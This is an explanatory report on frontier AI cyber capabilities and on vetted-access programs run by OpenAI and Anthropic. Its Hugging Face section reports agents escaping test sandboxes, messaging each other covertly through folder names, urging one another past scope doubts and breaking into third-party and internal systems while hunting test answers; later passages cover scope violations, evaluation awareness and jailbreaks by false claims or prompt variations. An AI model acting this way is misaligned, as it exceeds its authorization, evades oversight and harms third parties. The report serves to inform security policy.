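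If a better model raises the share of reports that are real to 50%, the cost per flaw falls to $1,920, but the hours of review and release rise from 1,000 to 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the paper's main claim, that the bottleneck moves from finding flaws to fixing them. To use the formula on a real model, an outsider needs the number of reports, the share confirmed and the hours spent. Announcements tend to list the successes, such as the 271 Firefox bugs that Mozilla credited to Anthropic's Mythos. Someone without access can't rerun the search to count the false reports that came with them.

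Saxe (2026) makes the broadest case against restriction in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it, while attackers can take open models that are only months behind the frontier, remove the safety training, and retrain them for hacking. Saxe therefore proposes that frontier cyber capabilities be widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and that American companies release more open models.

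Saxe also expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models, because the companies monitor how they are used. That is plausible for careful groups, but the low-skilled attacker in the GAO report used commercial AI services.

### The case for tighter limits

When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, its developer has reason to err toward caution, because it can add users later but can't recall an exploit that someone has already copied. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that open-weight models favor attackers, have weaker protection and can't be withdrawn, so the checks before release have to be right.

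The harm also depends on who gains the ability. A state intelligence service may learn little from a model that writes exploits at level 5, but a small criminal gang would gain a great deal. Gangs are also the attackers most likely to be stopped by an identity check or a blocked request.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) criticizes policies that restrict only the model, but considers a good argument for them. In its tests, a system that used expert-built tools and guidance found all nine target flaws, while one working autonomously found none. Building the tools and guidance took months of skilled work, so an ordinary attacker without the frontier model might find no flaws. The paper replies that the groups policymakers worry about most have the necessary skill, and that anyone can reuse such tools once somebody publishes them. It still regards model restrictions as necessary,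 but would also require those who produce or rely on capability figures to make sure the measurements are sound.

Open models don't yet make restriction pointless either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, published in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. The leading closed models scored much higher, but the testers had turned off their safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not have had the full advantage.

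### How far open models trail

AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model from the previous November. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

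Another study, summarized in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, estimated that the older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind on a different set of tests. The agreement between the estimates makes a lag of about half a year more credible, although *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that AISI's longer-range evidence comes from only a few simulated networks.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. If the same lag applied to the models that broke into AISI's hardened network in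 November 2026, open models would catch up with them by about the middle of 2027.

Open models may be more useful to attackers than this comparison suggests. They are much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and their safeguards are easy to bypass. GLM-5.2 had almost no safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

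The lag between release dates also doesn't show how much extra time a restriction gives defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes that lag from the time attackers need to find an adequate substitute and the time defenders need to put protection in place. A gang that buys a stolen login has a substitute on the first day, while a utility that has never heard of the model may still have no protection when the open version arrives. The paper recommends that anyone who claims a restriction gives defenders more time should name the groups affected, list each group's substitutes, and state what protection will be ready and when.

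### How long patches take

Published figures allow a rough comparison between the lag and the time it takes to fix a flaw. Companies took 52 days on average to fix the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported in 2021. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations then needed about 55 days to patch half of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, and that about 8% were still open after a year. Suppose defenders find a flaw 30 days after they get a restricted model:

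| Event | Defenders get access at once | Defenders wait 60 days for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | Day 30 | Day 90 |
| The software company releases a patch | Day 82 | Day 142 |
| Half of installations have the patch | Day 137 | Day 197 |

A lag of four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days. If defenders get access immediately, half of installations are protected after more than 120 days but well before 210. With a two-month wait for approval, that point comes only shortly before day 210. Even then, the other half of installations are still exposed.

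The estimate is probably optimistic for ordinary flaws, because organizations tend to patch flaws faster when they are already under attack. It also assumes that software companies can keep up with all the real flaws that AI tools now find, though someone has to review and release a fix for each one. AI could shorten these steps, but hospitals and utilities will still have to test patches before they install them.

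Computers that nobody updates stay exposed long after a patch exists. In March 2017, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had secretly used for years. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to spread through computers without the patch, including many in British hospitals.

Early restricted access is therefore most useful to companies that can fix their own software before releasing it and to cloud services that can update every customer at once. The framework suggests giving major software developers a standard head start, such as 90 days, to use a new model to find flaws in their own products. Based on the figures above, that is enough time to fix many flaws but not for most customers to install the patches.

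The rural water utility needs help that doesn't depend on defenders having a head start. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. In August 2026, OpenAI's open letter *Collective cyberdefense* asked governments to give water utilities defensive AI and hands-on support through trusted providers. A critic quoted in CPO Magazine wanted public money to pay for the basics first, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet and keeping backups. Disconnecting a controller from the internet makes it harder to attack with any model, and the utility can do it without anyone's approval.

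## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

Since February 2026, OpenAI has acted on its case for wide access through a program first called Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak. People who pass a check get models that refuse less security work. By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using the program, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

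Verifying users doesn't determine what their AI agents will do. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to.

### From the pilot to Blue and Red

The February pilot loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for some users. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to have fewer requests blocked, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI still prohibited approved users from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without authorization.

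In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the model for the highest tiers, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had retrained to refuse fewer requests. The model could also analyze compiled programs, so an analyst could examine suspected malware without its source code.

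OpenAI wanted to rely on objective criteria and automate more of the decisions. It didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Even so, large companies were prominent among the early participants. Of the 17 organizations listed in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or investment firms and the rest were technology or security companies. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

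OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at the three levels of access available by May. One prompt linked to a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and asked for an exploit. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused a second request to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered for work such as penetration testing, built a tool for attacking the live site and tried it on a local test server. The models differed mainly in which requests they would fulfill, since OpenAI had trained the Cyber version to be more permissive and didn't expect it to score higher on every test.

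On August 10, OpenAI divided the program into its current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, that screen security requests. Red gives them models OpenAI trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Blue for most defenders and Red for teams that develop exploits or do red teaming.

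| Access | Who qualifies | What OpenAI checks | What changes | Account security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | No security vetting | Full safeguards | Ordinary login |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations doing authorized defensive work | Identity, plus a legal statement about how they will use the model | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without system-level blocks | Hardware key for individuals; separate process for organizations |
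| Daybreak Red | Approved users who do advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red teaming | The same, plus a request for Red access | Specialized models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuse far less | As for Blue |
| GPT-6 Cyber, at launch | Selected Red customers | OpenAI's selection from within Red | Newer specialized model with training to stay in scope | API requests only from approved networks by default |

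### What applicants have to show

Individuals show a government ID and go through identity checks run by the company Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These checks mainly establish identity, so a hobbyist without an employer could pass them.

According to an OpenAI help page, organizations apply through an administrator, and an employee who starts an application can't submit it alone. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* ties an organization's access to a named workspace or to an API project for internal use only.

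Users also make a legal statement about their work. The statement gives OpenAI grounds to act against users who lie, but it doesn't prove that the owner of a target system agreed to a test.

OpenAI has tightened login security several times. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on a phishing-protection setting. In August, OpenAI announced that every individual in Daybreak would need a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login, from September 1. According to its troubleshooting page, OpenAI later gave existing users until October 1. Those who don't comply return to standard access.

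The required setting also disables passwords, login codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. In the earlier screening example, criminals who stole accounts outnumbered dishonest applicants who passed the check, so these measures address the larger group. They do little against malware on a computer where the user is already logged in, or against a user who deliberately shares access.

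In its August post, OpenAI promised better monitoring of approved users, and FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that the company was also tightening restrictions on high-risk organizations and jurisdictions. An applicant who can't complete verification can follow the instructions on the eligibility page or contact support. The program's announcements don't describe an appeal to anyone outside OpenAI.

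### How much the tiers change

OpenAI measured the effect of the tiers with a set of high-risk requests, such as combining several exploits, getting around a login, or gaining administrator rights. OpenAI reported these completion rates in August:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red | 57.3% |
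| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes the system-level blocks but not the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. The model would still refuse most of these requests from a penetration tester with Blue access. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, such as analyzing malware or checking a patch, but the August post doesn't give completion rates for those tasks. The test also measures how often a model responds, not whether the exploit works.

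One of OpenAI's examples shows how much Red permits. The prompt was a request for a tool to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided an approach, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. A red team might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal. But the prompt didn't identify the Mac's owner, and a thief could use the tool to get into someone's accounts. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would keep blocking for approved defenders.

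Red's models aren't better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter reports. In a harder test of exploits against Chrome's V8 engine, Sol did best within the usual limit of 300 steps. GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to use more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

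### What the models have found

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine. In the first, V8 skipped a safety check when converting certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, V8 might wrongly treat the position as inside the list, letting an attacker read or change memory outside it. The second flaw could let an attacker escape the sandbox that V8 uses to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the problem.

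The same post reports more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges, three critical flaws in a popular database, and at least five in a mobile operating system. It doesn't name these products. OpenAI said it was working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix the flaws. Curl's experience with far fewer reports suggests that handling 400 kernel flaws is a lot of work for maintainers.

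In an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber, researchers found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Mozilla's ratings make the count stronger evidence than one from OpenAI alone.

These results show what the models can do, but not how much approved users have achieved with them. The evidence for that is mostly users' testimony. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish that statement, and SpecterOps had early access.

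### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a secret text called a flag. The models ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because OpenAI wanted to measure their abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of what followed to 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved.

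Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could download software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. They found flaws that let them send requests to the internet through this server. They also used it to leave one another messages in folder names, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

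On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day, agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

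The agents were looking for answers to the test. Most had already worked out the correct flag from public code. But some had read that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they passed this on to the others. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

The agents' written reasoning includes doubts about scope. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but then went back to looking for a solution. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent may therefore weigh a user's instructions about scope against messages from other agents.

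An internal research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release was mainly responsible, and the company says GPT-5.6-Cyber wasn't involved. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol is the general model that OpenAI offered through Blue in August, and GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on it. Red customers may also create conditions like those in the test by giving an agent that rarely refuses requests a very hard target and letting it run for long periods.

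OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this behavior was. OpenAI has since restricted internet access further, built more isolated sandboxes, and put more computing power into monitoring the models' reasoning.

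OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run agents in sandboxes, specify which systems and actions are allowed, and review risky actions before the agent carries them out. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, an automatic reviewer can check those risky actions. These precautions reduce the risk, but OpenAI's own agents escaped isolation through flaws the company didn't know about, and a small security firm would find it hard to build a better sandbox than OpenAI's.

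### Training a model to stay in scope

OpenAI tried to address the problem through the model's training with GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training it to find and confirm exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set." It is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model with this rating could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

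OpenAI's main test of whether a model stays in scope, ExploitGym Honeypot, is based on the Hugging Face incident. The model gets a difficult assignment in an environment that also contains supporting services with deliberately weak security. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation, even if it would help with the assignment. Riley reports that without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left its scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

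The older model broke the rules in about one run in 18, and the newer one in about one in 1,400. A firm that gave an agent 100 equally tempting jobs a week, without the instructions, would expect five or six violations a week from the older model and about one every 14 weeks from the newer one.

A result of zero doesn't rule out violations. If OpenAI had graded 1,500 runs with the instructions, for instance, seeing no violations would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2% at the 95% confidence level. The boundaries of a real network may also be less clear than those in the test.

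OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also cites evidence of evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested and may behave differently. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests found scope violations and gaps in monitoring. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other programs depend on, so even one violation could affect people far from the original target. These results concern Astra rather than GPT-6 Cyber, which had further training, but they give outsiders a good reason to repeat the scope tests on the newer model.

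Better scope training also won't help a model detect a dishonest user. If a customer falsely tells GPT-6 Cyber that a stranger's server is within scope, the model could attack that server illegally while following its instructions exactly. OpenAI therefore needs identity checks and monitoring to catch dishonest customers, as well as scope training to keep an honest customer's agent from exceeding its authorization.

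At launch, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers because of concerns that malicious users could greatly strengthen their attacks with it, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks, and to create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. The AI security lab Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, but better at long tasks with many steps. For many users, its main advantages over Astra may therefore be fewer refusals and better control.

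### False blocks, stored data and cost

Leading AI models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Security researchers had also complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber persistently refused requests, so even people with access to OpenAI's most permissive model couldn't always use it for their work. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, but only Red customers benefit.

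Some customers may also object to OpenAI seeing their prompts. A penetration tester's prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a client's network, and the client may not want another company to store them. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, but it warned in April that it might limit this for those using its more permissive models. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about who is using them and why.

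While the security setting required of individuals is on, OpenAI doesn't use their conversations for training. This gives them some protection, but it doesn't mean OpenAI has promised to delete the conversations. If OpenAI keeps them to detect misuse, it also has to protect them from thieves and its own staff. But a provider that keeps nothing would have trouble investigating an approved user who attacks someone.

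Cost is another barrier for small organizations. On September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, with the goal of having defenders use it within six months. OpenAI gives priority to organizations with limited security resources, including water utilities, electricity providers, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. A pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares security information among US state and local bodies, combines access with training and hands-on help.

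The $1 billion figure may overstate OpenAI's cost, since much of the support consists of its own products, which it can probably provide for less than customers would pay. Recipients would have to use about $5.5 million a day to spend it all in six months, which is a lot for organizations with few people to check the results. In the earlier example of a model searching for flaws, staff time made up nearly all the cost, so the training and technical support may help a small utility more than the credits do.

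OpenAI hasn't published how often approved users are refused help with honest work or how often they misuse their access, so outsiders can't judge how well its vetting works. Its completion test measures how often the models complete high-risk requests that OpenAI chose, which doesn't establish how often a hospital's security team gets blocked in its daily work. Without a misuse rate, outsiders also can't tell whether Red's 95% completion rate has mainly helped defenders or has given some attackers a better tool.

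## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had falsely told its Claude model that they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses. The claim was easy to make, and the model had no way to check it. In 2026, Anthropic created two programs to vet people outside the conversation. Anthropic chose the organizations for Project Glasswing, while security professionals must apply to the Cyber Verification Program and supply evidence.

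### The organizations Anthropic picked

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software, but withheld the model from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such a model from causing severe harm.

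The first partners maintained software that much of the internet depends on, but few came from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some from those sectors. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*.

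For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners on that basis puts a scarce tool where each fix protects the most people, but it leaves out nearly every local hospital, small utility and independent researcher. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities. Limiting access to selected partners also didn't stop people without approval from using Mythos in April.

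In August, Anthropic began offering some of the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos works in the background and the user receives only a finished item, such as a patch or a security alert. These users can't ask the model for an exploit. In Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, Mythos scans a customer's own code and suggests fixes.

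This could suit a small software company, which needs the fixes more than access to the model. But a list of flaws in popular open-source code would also help an attacker, and the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic checks who owns the code.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity. A later count, covering April to July, put the partners' total at 129,000 or more verified flaws, including more than 33,000 of high or critical severity. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, this total comes from survey data on some of the partners, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share is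 still unpatched.

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures for its own scanning of open-source software with Mythos and other Claude models. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
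| Patched | 629 |

Most of the findings are waiting for a person to check them. The outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how severe it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all the findings. By May, other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

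Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) presents a much bleaker picture. It reports that only 217 flaws were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same two months. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by publication.

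The ledger, which Garrity treats as a record of Glasswing's results, covers Anthropic's open-source scanning but not what partners found in their own products. It also appears to undercount fixes. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, and Garrity could attribute 442 entries in the CVE catalog to Anthropic.

The 629 patches amount to 1.7% of all possible flaws but 12% of those Anthropic has reported to maintainers. The 12% figure is a fairer measure of maintainers' progress, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model.

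Garrity's point about the confirmation rate is stronger. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it measures how often the models find a real bug rather than how often a report is useful.

Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws in Garrity's count. Some of the others may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. According to Todd, attackers exploit flaws found by AI at roughly the same rate as other flaws.

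In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, threat research and on-site engineers to people who protect the control systems of power grids, water systems and transportation networks. The engineers could help a utility that knows of more weaknesses than its staff can fix.

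### The three tiers of October 2026

The original Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. On October 6, the company combined it with Glasswing in a program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

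These are the rules as of early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
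| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of the team's or firm's security work | Also authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
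| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts different evidence from different kinds of applicants. A testing firm can qualify with one item in its own name, such as CREST or CHECK accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalog. A company's in-house team needs proof of a serious security program, such as a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least 12 months. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certificates, published work or a redacted test report. The required background checks also matter because certificates prove little about intentions.

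Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

In the two upper tiers, an organization can add only people on the team named in its application. On API accounts, every administrator counts toward the limit on people, and if the organization exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within it. Anthropic gives conflicting instructions on API keys for these tiers. In the application checklist, it asks organizations to replace the keys at least every seven days, but in the setup steps, it tells them to turn the keys off.

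From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends switching to Workload Identity Federation, which automatically gives programs short-lived credentials, so a stolen one soon stops working.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
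- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks, to test how much difference the tiers make. Todd reports that the safeguards on the public model stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

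OpenAI's tiers have a similar gap, with little help for attack work in the Blue tier and a great deal in the Red tier. Anthropic's classifiers would not have blocked a dishonest Red Team user in this test, so the program depends heavily on vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

### Three applicants

An independent bug bounty hunter has the simplest application. She needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of her work, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. A link to her public bounty profile could speed up the review. If Anthropic approves her, she should get Defense Access in about two days. Under the rules, independent bounty work counts as *internal use*, which every approved tier covers, so she needs no further permission.

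She can then use the model to confirm that a flaw is real. But developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals, so she may be blocked when a bounty program asks her to prove how much damage a flaw could do.

Registering a company might help her, because a testing firm of any size meets the evidence requirement for Red Team Access if it has a recent CVE credit in its own name. She would still have to satisfy the tier's security controls, and Anthropic says meeting its criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

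A small testing firm faces more steps. Imagine that it has four testers, two of whom hold the OSCP certificate, and that it registered 18 months ago but has no accreditation or CVE credit. Anthropic accepts such a firm's application if it supplies all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
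- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The firm also has to apply from an Enterprise or API account, because a Team plan qualifies only for Defense Access. The review should take two weeks but is likely to take longer. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that in the meantime.

Even after Anthropic grants Red Team Access, the firm can't use it for clients. Security work for customers counts as *external use*, and each service needs a separate approval, which takes about another week. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may receive only the finished report. Anthropic can remove the firm from the program if it tests a client's network before it has this approval. If the firm takes these steps one after the other, it should expect to wait at least three weeks before its first client test.

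If Anthropic refuses a firm Red Team Access, the firm may still have Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. An eight-month-old firm would have to wait until it is a year old, unless it earned an accreditation or a CVE credit first.

The third applicant is a power grid company's in-house team of 12, which tests the company's control systems. Running a grid doesn't by itself qualify the company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most infrastructure operators. To get Specialized Access, the team must show that it has authority to test grid systems and list the tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. It would make sense for the team to get Red Team Access first and record what the safeguards block.

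Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government and sets no target date for a decision. If the team is approved, it still can't use the model to cause physical damage. It could presumably demonstrate that an intruder can reach a transformer's controls, but it would have to stop before harming the equipment.

The government's role could be a problem for teams outside the United States, especially after the US order of June 2026 to bar foreign nationals. A version of the rules that Anthropic published in October listed several reasons for refusing an organization that had done nothing wrong. One was the risk that the organization's government could compel it to share its access, which resembles Microsoft's concern about Chinese members of its early-warning program. Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly served military, intelligence or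 police customers. The current rules omit this list, so a refused team has less information about why it was refused.

All three applicants have the same limited recourse. After a refusal, they can reapply in seven days and keep using the public models and any tier they already have. Anthropic also has sole discretion over removals. The rules describe no outside appeal and no way to contest a removal. Losing access would be worst for the testing firm, which might have to finish a client's test with other tools.

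### Approvals and continued blocks

In September, shortly before the new tiers, Anthropic emailed the company Fintable to approve it for the program (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). The approval lifted the default blocks on "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases", but only for the uses Fintable had described in its application.

Ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure stayed blocked, although red teams also rely on command-and-control tools such as Cobalt Strike. Red Team Access now lets them develop offensive tools, but the published rules don't specify whether that includes command-and-control software.

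Escape, a company that sells automated attack testing, also announced its approval. Its technology chief, Antoine Carossio, said the program gave the company verified access for its research. Companies have a commercial reason to publicize an approval but little reason to mention a refusal. Anthropic's help pages give no approval or refusal rates, so these accounts don't show how an ordinary applicant is likely to fare.

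Anthropic warns approved members in every tier that they may still face refusals and blocks on permitted work while it refines its safeguards. It tells them to check that an administrator has given them access, that they are in the right workspace and that the work fits their tier. On Enterprise and API accounts, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to a role or workspace, so setup mistakes probably cause some of these blocks.

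The September email also linked to a form for reporting blocks that users believe are wrong. Anthropic said its team would review each case and use the feedback to improve the safeguards. It didn't promise a response time, so a tester with one weekend to examine a client's network may have to finish without the model.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Members of the program normally have to let Anthropic retain their data. For models as capable as Mythos, it keeps business customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreaking method in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A system that deleted each prompt after checking it could miss the pattern.

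By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

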